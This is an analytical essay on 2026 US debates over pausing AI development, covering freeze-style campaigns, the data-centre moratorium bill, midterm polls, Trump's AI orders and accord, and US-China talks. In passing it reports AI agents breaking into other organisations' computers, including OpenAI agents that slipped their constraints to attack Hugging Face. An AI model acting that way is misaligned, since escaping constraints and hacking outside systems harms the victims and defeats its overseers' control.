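The Center for AI Safety has ties to groups on both the left and the right. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable's organisers include veterans of the climate movement, and that one of its strategists also works for the centre. The Miami Herald reports that Humans First, a conservative group against AI, was a spin-off from the centre. Its chair is Amy Kremer, a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative movement of the Obama years. The Freeze campaign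 tried to appeal to the whole country through a single organisation based in St. Louis. Separate groups for the left and right might work better, because people can hear the case from someone they already trust. But the groups may want different things once there is a bill to vote on.

Critics have also attacked the shared origin. Protos stresses the centre's funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much of the work on AI safety. It notes that Irreplaceable offers organisers $2,000 a week and does not name its donors, and it quotes a sceptic who called the campaign "astroturfing", or faking a grass-roots movement. Like Reagan's charge about foreign agents, this criticism concerns who is promoting the idea rather than whether it is good, but the links between Irreplaceable and the centre are real. Irreplaceable could answer part of the criticism by naming its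 donors.

Irreplaceable's plan for the next few years partly resembles Forsberg and Sommaripa's. According to *Our Plan*, the group will build a base in 2026 and bring other organisations together in 2027. In 2028, a presidential election year, it will press every politician to endorse its aims, and it wants binding rules in force by January 2030. The Freeze campaign also reached its electoral stage in a presidential election year, 1984. Reagan was running for re-election then, but Trump cannot run again, so the Republican nominee in 2028 may be freer to support a pause.

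The group tells people AI could kill them and demands a freeze "now", yet it expects the rules to take more than three years. That may be realistic about Congress, but a freeze in 2030 would start from whatever models companies have built by then.

Other groups acted before 2028. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules. The parties have kept cooperating more easily in Congress, where the demands are weaker. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democratic chairs and one Republican. Its members want to limit the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership, which is a weaker demand than asking American companies to stop.

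### Lovely's argument

The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the most developed case for following the nuclear freeze movement's example in "Freeze AI!", which The Nation published on 25 September 2026. He argues that AI companies are racing to replace people with machines. Even if the technology is unprecedented, he thinks resistance to it has a precedent in the freeze movement, which he says changed the course of a similarly powerful project.

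He attributes the movement's appeal to the form of its demand. Forsberg had noticed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked only one side to hold back. A bilateral freeze was simple enough for people without technical training to understand and too ambitious to get lost in the details. It therefore attracted an unlikely coalition of retired admirals, balanced-budget supporters, pacifists and trade unions. Books and films then made the danger vivid. Lovely mentions Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 book about possible human extinction, and the film *The Day After*.

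Lovely says this pressure helped start a process in which the two countries cut their arsenals by more than 80 percent, far more than a freeze would have. He concludes that an AI treaty is a realistic goal. He complains that AI policy belongs to a "priesthood" of experts who have preferred detailed proposals and private influence to building a movement. He wants ordinary people to unite behind a clear demand instead.

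Lovely also explains how the freeze became a partisan issue. Because the main Democratic candidates had endorsed it, Reagan's victory in 1984 looked like a vote against it. Lovely cites Maar's report that Kehler regretted allying with politicians who had signed on only because they were dissatisfied with Reagan. By then, he writes, an issue that had once been bipartisan was "heavily polarized".

Lovely is right about Kehler's regret, but he dates the partisan split too late. The House had already divided mainly along party lines more than a year before the Democrats chose a nominee. If Lovely's dating were correct, AI campaigners could avoid a similar split by keeping their distance from presidential candidates. The congressional votes suggest that this would not be enough if a president opposed the campaigners and his party followed him.

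Lovely's argument is weakest where it credits the movement with the cuts in nuclear weapons. Most of the 80 percent reduction came after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the INF Treaty depended heavily on Gorbachev. Lovely writes that the campaign "proved" a simple, bilateral demand could bend powerful nations. There is good evidence that it affected Reagan's rhetoric, but that is a much smaller achievement. His advice about the form of the demand is better supported, because it rests on polls and ballot results, where the freeze did win. The groups asking for an American freeze have only partly followed that advice.

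Lovely acknowledges that the nuclear campaigners had some obvious advantages, such as a danger that nobody could deny.

### The case against pausing

On 30 November Semafor reported on an anti-AI group's new campaign. The next day Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, mocked people "seeking to freeze AI development" for taking the nuclear freeze as their model. He quoted Charles Krauthammer's earlier description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Rothman writes for *National Review*, the conservative magazine that opposed Reagan's INF Treaty in 1987, so it may not support a policy of restraint even if a Republican president signs it.

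Krauthammer's criticism may not apply to AI. He was defending nuclear deterrence, which worked because each side could destroy the other however many warheads it added. It is far from obvious that having the better AI model would keep a rival in check in a similar way. Rothman is a little unfair in writing that opponents of AI have "settled" on the freeze. Some prefer the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone, proposed an AI agreement modelled on the NPT.

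The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, had argued against that model in August. It was responding to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who wanted an equivalent of the NPT for AI, and to Sanders, who was demanding a pause. It first objected that the NPT had not worked, since five countries had nuclear weapons when it took effect and nine have them now. The site argued that American power did more to stop the spread, because allies such as Japan and South Korea expected the United States to defend them.

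The argument about alliances is strong, but four new nuclear powers in more than half a century does not clearly show that the treaty failed. Of the four, only North Korea signed the treaty and then built a bomb. India and Pakistan never joined, and neither did Israel, which had probably built its first weapons before the treaty existed. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There were fewer, though the treaty was not the only reason.

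The NPT is also a poor guide to a freeze. It required countries without the bomb to stay without it and let the others keep building, whereas Stop the AI Race wants the two leading countries to restrain themselves. If one cheated, the other could start again. Such an agreement would still need something like the NPT later, to stop third countries from catching up and overtaking them.

The Free Beacon's second objection is that a pause would come too late. Developers have already released "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese hackers have used one to attack Taiwanese government websites. A pause would stop developers from building more capable models, but no treaty can recall those already released. A nuclear freeze would likewise have left existing warheads in their silos. A pause would still have a real drawback, because attackers could keep finding new uses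 for the models they already had, while defenders could no longer count on better ones to repair the weaknesses being exploited.

The article ends by arguing that "unilateral disarmament does not work", in response to a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of AI computing power in the United States. "Disarmament" is the wrong word, since American companies would keep the models they have. The objection that the bill is unilateral is fairer, and pause advocates do not all answer it the same way. Davis would agree that one country cannot safely stop alone, which is why he wants a treaty. His reasoning supports a treaty but does not explain how the United States could get China to sign one, or how either country would know that the other had stopped.

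The Free Beacon treats three different proposals as one. Mallaby wanted shared safety principles, the employees wanted tools for pacing AI development, and Sanders demanded a halt. The article also calls Sanders "many-manored" and brings up Ocasio-Cortez's remarks about "woke" politics. Neither detail has any bearing on AI, but both show conservative readers whose idea this is. The article still grants that both politicians have identified important problems, which is more than Reagan's allies usually granted the freeze movement.

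On the Senate floor on 2 December, Sanders said that anyone who dismissed him as an alarmist was expecting Americans to rely on the good character of a few very rich company owners. This reasonably answers the suggestion that companies can regulate themselves, but it does not address China. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), the speech followed an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that people could lose control of them. Davis had described this situation outside OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, in which one company slows down and the others do not have to.

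## The data-centre moratorium bill and the 2026 elections

The bill Sanders had been promoting since March would not have required Anthropic to halt its models, because it restricts data centres rather than AI training. His office nevertheless described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Much of the voting and polling in 2026 was also about data centres rather than a pause.

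### What the bill would halt

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centres, and upgrading existing ones, from the day it became law. The ban would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or a very dense power supply, whatever the owner uses it for, which could include a large supercomputer for weather forecasting.

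The moratorium has no end date. Congress would have to end it expressly, after passing laws that meet these conditions:

- The federal government reviews AI products before their release and approves them only if they are safe and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
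- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They have the consent of the communities they affect, and they create union jobs.

Only the first condition is about whether AI is safe. A Republican who feared losing control of AI but disliked union labour rules would have to accept those rules to support the bill. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time, so the conditions mainly list what the sponsors want in return for letting construction resume.

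The bill's findings quote several heads of AI companies in support of a pause. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei had attached a similar condition. The bill's moratorium would take effect whether or not anyone else paused.

The bill relies on an export ban rather than a treaty. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The United States would not have such laws itself when the ban began, and probably no other country would either, so the ban would at first apply to allies as well as China. It would make it harder for American companies to move their construction abroad and give other governments a reason to adopt similar rules.

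China could still build data centres with its own chips, however, and American inspectors could not visit them, because the energy secretary's powers to inspect sites and issue subpoenas would apply only in the United States. The sponsors' claim that the bill would "stop a global race", quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, is therefore too strong. The Free Beacon's own claim that the bill would let other countries surpass American companies is more plausible for a country that makes its own chips than for one that buys them from the United States.

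### Why it is not a pause on training

The nearest nuclear equivalent to this bill would have been a ban on building new missile factories or improving existing ones, while letting the existing ones keep producing missiles. The table compares the bill with a pause on training more capable models.

| What an AI company might want to do | Under the moratorium | Under a pause on training |
|---|---|---|
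| Build a new data centre | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Fit better chips in an existing one | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Train a more capable model in an existing one | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Keep selling its current models | Allowed | Allowed |

The second row is uncertain because the bill does not define "upgrading". Even on a strict reading, companies could make a good deal of progress. A company that uses a quarter of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers could double its computing power for training by serving a third fewer customers. Its researchers could also find ways to train a better model with the same chips. The moratorium would probably slow AI development more and more over time, but would not stop it.

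In the summer Sanders also demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "pause AI development", and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. The bill he had already written would not require such a pause.

### Sponsors and progress

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The cosponsors come from nine states, including Alabama and Tennessee, so the bill had some reach beyond the big coastal cities. But she and her cosponsors made up only about 5 percent of the roughly 214 House Democrats. Sanders, an independent, is the only senator named on the text he introduced. By contrast, the 1982 nuclear freeze resolution had a Republican co-author and, within weeks, the support of 20 senators.

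In its report on the announcement, carried by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Republicans controlled both at the time. If this Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill dies and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### How the parties campaigned

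The Democrats most likely to run for president in 2028 mainly asked for oversight. Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* describes their proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches" for AI systems. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania wanted federal rules requiring outside checks on AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona planned a fund, paid for by those companies, to support workers hurt by the technology. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia went furthest, saying that a capable president would send inspectors into the laboratories and "lead the world toward an AI treaty". Such a treaty might include a pause, but his remark did not commit him to one.

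Other Democrats wanted to avoid the subject. In September, Politico reported that party advisers were privately telling candidates in close races not to talk about regulating AI, for fear that technology companies would pay for attack advertisements, according to Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'*. Warren Gunnels, a senior aide to Sanders, bluntly told candidates to ignore the advice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had joined the Republican Jay Obernolte of California in sponsoring a bill that would stop states from regulating AI for three years. That description comes from the bill's opponents, in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), but it still shows that the parties can cooperate against limits on AI as well as for them.

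Some Republicans became less supportive of data centres as public opposition grew. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Public Citizen then found the state still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic permit system. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and the Republican candidate for the Senate, also changed his position. Both men were moving away from Trump, who backed data centres throughout. But they were responding to complaints about the sites, and neither change was a call for AI companies to stop training models.

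Campaign groups also formed on both sides. On 7 October, the day Gold reported the progressive Guardrails Action's threat to candidates, a super PAC with a similar name, Guardrails Alliance, began a campaign against candidates backed by the AI industry. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), the group was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Targeting both parties made sense if the group wanted to keep AI from becoming one party's issue, but it also meant attacking some Democrats whom progressives needed to win the House.

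Humans First, the conservative group that Amy Kremer chairs, published an "America First AI Policy" nine days later. Its two main proposals are export controls, which would hold back foreign competitors, and visa restrictions, which would keep out some foreigners (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Neither would directly stop an American company from training a larger model, though some companies might find it harder to hire researchers. Sanders's bill also includes export controls, so conservatives who want to keep chips from China could support that part of the bill without accepting a moratorium at home.

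The two sides could agree more easily on regulation. Progressive groups such as Public Citizen joined the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding federal safety standards and compulsory independent audits, and urged Congress not to override strong state laws. They called these measures a minimum and did not include a pause.

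### The money

The AI industry had spent at least $65 million on the midterms by July, according to a Business Insider report cited by Common Dreams, and other estimates were much higher. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, at $8 million, was about an eighth of the $65 million figure. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, separately promised $100 million to help the Republican Party and candidates he liked, but he has many political interests, so not all of that should be counted as spending on AI.

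The industry's money went to both parties, which is why Guardrails Alliance could find targets in both. In the best-known case, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, lost a Democratic primary after AI companies spent millions of dollars against him. The money may not have decided the result, but the defeat made other Democrats' advisers nervous. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that super PACs favouring AI struggled to turn their spending into victories in the general election. That is unsurprising if much of the money went to Republicans, since few of them could have won in such a bad year for their party, whatever anyone spent.

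### What the polls measured

The most useful poll on party differences is by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives its margin of error as 2.9 points. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a poll on the risks of AI and competition with China, which Politico published on 16 September. A third survey, of 1,000 adults in August, was about data centres. The researchers who ran it describe it in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026).

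| Subject of the question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could really destroy humanity | Politico, September | 63% see a real possibility |
| The pace of AI development | AP-NORC, September | 64% say too fast (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) |
| A data centre in the respondent's community | Researchers' survey, August | 65% opposed (76% of Democrats, 52% of Republicans) |
| Slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries | Politico, September | Split |

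The first three figures are almost the same, but they measure different things. A person can think AI might destroy humanity and still want her own country to build it first. Another may think the pace is too fast but want only longer tests before each release. None of these questions was about a halt to training, so they don't show that 64 percent of Americans want a pause.

The question in the last row comes closest to mentioning the downside of a slowdown, and it is the only one without a clear majority. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep a lead over other countries. But Politico's question describes a country that slows down and may lose its lead. A treaty like the one Stop the AI Race wants would require China to stop as well, so some people who answered no might support such a treaty.

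Opposition to data centres is a poor substitute for any of this. When people in the August survey explained their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the effect on their quality of life, and 10 percent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. Since 65 percent opposed a data centre, at most about one in five opponents gave that reason.

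The AP-NORC results are more encouraging for those hoping to keep AI out of party politics. Most Republicans and most Democrats said AI is developing too fast, and about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in each party, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own was better on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

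Both parties could still claim the issue. Their voters were already 22 points apart on the pace of AI. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. A politician who wanted to turn Republicans against a slowdown could stress competition with China, and one who presented it as an environmental measure might turn them against it unintentionally. Trump was weakly placed to sway opinion on AI, though, since only 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of it and 67 percent disapproved.

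### Did AI move votes?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 24 November they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, after taking nine from the Republicans. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) calls this their biggest midterm gain in the Senate since 1958.

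CBS News (2026) concluded from exit polls that the election was a referendum on Trump. Voters were unhappy about the economy and the cost of living. Most thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been wrong.

There is more disagreement about data centres. In NBC's exit poll, which Nazzaro and Frazin cite, 23 percent of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also says they were a major factor for over half of voters, but the networks seem to have used the same survey, so this is not independent evidence. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used the result to claim that a majority of voters considered data centres a top issue. That is an exaggeration, because most of that majority called them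 "major" rather than "crucial".

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" when Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. A Republican pollster may have some interest in playing down an issue that hurt his party, but his figure need not conflict with the exit poll. Voters can call many things a major factor, while a question about what drove their vote makes them choose. Someone angry that a data centre had raised her electricity bill might have chosen the cost of living instead. The low figure suggests that AI itself decided very few votes, and the higher figures suggest that data centres added to existing discontent.

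Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard something similar from voters. He said they felt that the world was "spinning faster" and less in their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI was doing.

In the August survey, 48 percent of data-centre opponents planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, so such a gap would appear even if the issue changed nobody's vote. But opponents were still more likely to favour Democratic candidates after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic differences.

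This is decent evidence of a connection, but one survey taken in August cannot show which came first. A voter could have turned to the Democrats because she opposed a data centre, or chosen her candidate for other reasons and then adopted his view of data centres. The same figures imply that about 16 percent of all adults opposed a data centre nearby and still planned to vote Republican (25 percent of the 65 percent opposed). In the exit polls, too, most Republicans opposed a local data centre but predominantly voted for their party. Many voters had likewise backed Reagan in 1984 despite supporting the freeze.

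The effect of data centres on individual contests is harder to judge. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, attacked Senator Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data centres and beat him. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck, which is better evidence that it hurt him than environmental groups' later claims of credit. In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his permit halt a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium of her own, and Paxton lost to James Talarico, despite both men's late changes of position. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Alaska and Mississippi that year, so the Republicans in Ohio and Texas could have lost even without the data-centre issue.

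The local ballot measures show much more clearly how people vote on the issue apart from party. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41, including measures in Kansas and North Dakota. Local voters in Maine approved a 180-day moratorium, and voters in Ohio approved an outright ban. The Kansas measure was about a type of battery storage rather than data centres, so the count slightly overstates opposition to data centres. Even so, the record was more consistent than the nuclear freeze's in 1982, and unlike the freeze questions, at least some of these measures had direct legal effect. They also required less of voters, since residents of a town that rejects a data centre can still use AI that runs in another town.

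### What the new Congress could do

When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents to Cygnal's survey named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. The party's leaders seem to have other priorities. The Korea Times reports that their plans for the first 100 days centre on the cost of living, health care and oversight of the Trump administration.

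Even if Democrats took up the moratorium, they would have difficulty finding the votes to pass it. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or every Democrat plus at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. In June, nine House Democrats besides Ocasio-Cortez had put their names to the bill, so its sponsors would first have to persuade their own party.

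## The Trump administration between rejecting a slowdown and talking to China

Trump can veto any limit on AI that Congress passes before his term ends in January 2029. In 2026 he refused to slow AI development, but he also asked companies to let the government test new models, signed a safety accord with them, and agreed with Xi Jinping to talk about AI's dangers.

### The June order on new models

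Trump first planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI in May. A draft published by Politico would have given the government access to the most advanced models for 90 days before their release. He called off the signing on 21 May because he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributed the delay to industry objections, including those of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI adviser.

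The order Trump signed on 2 June lets officials see models before release, but it asks for only 30 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported, and companies can decline. It expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit for developing or distributing a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), so officials cannot use it to stop a model. A company that takes part might release a model a month later than it would have, but it can train the next one in the meantime.

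Even so, the order partly reversed Trump's own policy. Seventeen months earlier he had abolished Joe Biden's safety review, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. PPC Land calls the logic of the two policies "structurally identical", since both let the government examine a model before the public gets it. The White House contrasted Biden's top-down approach with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs a bipartisan AI caucus in Congress, criticised the order for what it still let companies release.

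Officials went over the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The resulting framework included a classified threshold, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). In September a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell how thorough the testing is while the framework is confidential.

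### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first.

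OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match his commitment to admit evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. Admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development, so Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace without yet promising one.

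Sacks, who still advised Trump, wrote that the company heads should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) presents this as support for a slowdown, though it reads at least as much like a dare. Sacks was right that a company can slow down whenever it likes, but it falls behind its rivals if it does so alone. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei had reason to want the government's help. Anthropic later halted its most advanced models without any agreement that bound its rivals.

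### The case against a slowdown

On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reported that he also thought federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse the technology.

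Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made the argument about China most fully. When asked in September about a pause, he pointed out that other countries were still developing AI and said, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." He later told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while "being first will better enable us to address those risks".

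This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a halt that China joins, because such an agreement would be meant to change the fact that Clayton started from. He could reply that nobody knows how to verify a Chinese halt, but that is a reason to work on verification as well as to keep going.

His argument also applies to some dangers more than others. Better American models might help the country defend itself against Chinese hackers, but they do not help it control a system that its own companies fail to understand, unless those companies use their lead to take more time. Trump's point about law enforcement is similarly limited. Prosecutors can charge a person who misuses a model, but it is less obvious whom to charge for the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after slipping out of their constraints.

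Some Republicans wanted more than this. Bannon and Beck, neither of whom holds office, had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The prohibition would apply to every developer, so in principle it avoids Clayton's objection. Lawmakers from both parties called for more action that autumn, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, but that could mean audits or reporting rules as easily as a slower pace. Abbott and Paxton, the best-known Republican candidates to change position, had done so only on data centres.

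### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

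The signers agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
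- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", in a remark quoted by ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The accord does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

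Like the first of Amodei's proposals, the accord brings in outside evaluators, but it does not address the pace of development. The companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, not about how fast to go, and a company could pass every audit while training larger models as quickly as it could afford to. The accord offered people who wanted a slowdown a substitute for one. It might still do some good, because a company that finds a dangerous fault is supposed to fix it, and the repair could take time.

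That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Campaigners use "superintelligence" only for future systems far beyond human ability, so a voter who has learned the government's term for AI in general could easily mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

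### Clayton's appointment

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials rather than a regulator. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry. In a post quoted by Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), Trump wrote that the force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans.

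Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so his report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Cybernews reports that his panel will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities". He could propose better reporting, but his instructions do not suggest new powers to stop a company. He had rejected a pause before he got the job.

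### The September agreement with China

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described "constructive exchanges" and said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). By July officials were planning talks for September, the first on AI since Trump's return to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

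On 24 September, the day Xi came to the White House, Trump said he expected no guardrails from the meeting. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote about AI, in a statement reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added, "That is China's position also." During the visit, however, Xi publicly urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

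The two governments nevertheless agreed on a dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits related to SI [super intelligence]" and that the two sides would meet again by November. It also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

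Such a channel could be valuable if, for example, an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide whether the United States had ordered the attack. But the two countries would use it after something had gone wrong, and it does not limit what either of them builds. Three days after the agreement became public, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

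### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies could rent remotely. At the summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

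The Chinese and American accounts of the meeting describe the AI discussion differently. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". This statement, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is broad enough to cover all of AI, but it records what Xi proposed, not anything Trump accepted.

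Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a firmer and much narrower agreement. He told CNBC on 20 November that people would always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI could not act on its own in "major military actions". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that competition between the United States and China would not affect the agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

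The same day, Trump gave reporters a third version. He joked that super intelligence "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He might have meant the military agreement Bessent described, or something wider that the two sides had yet to discuss.

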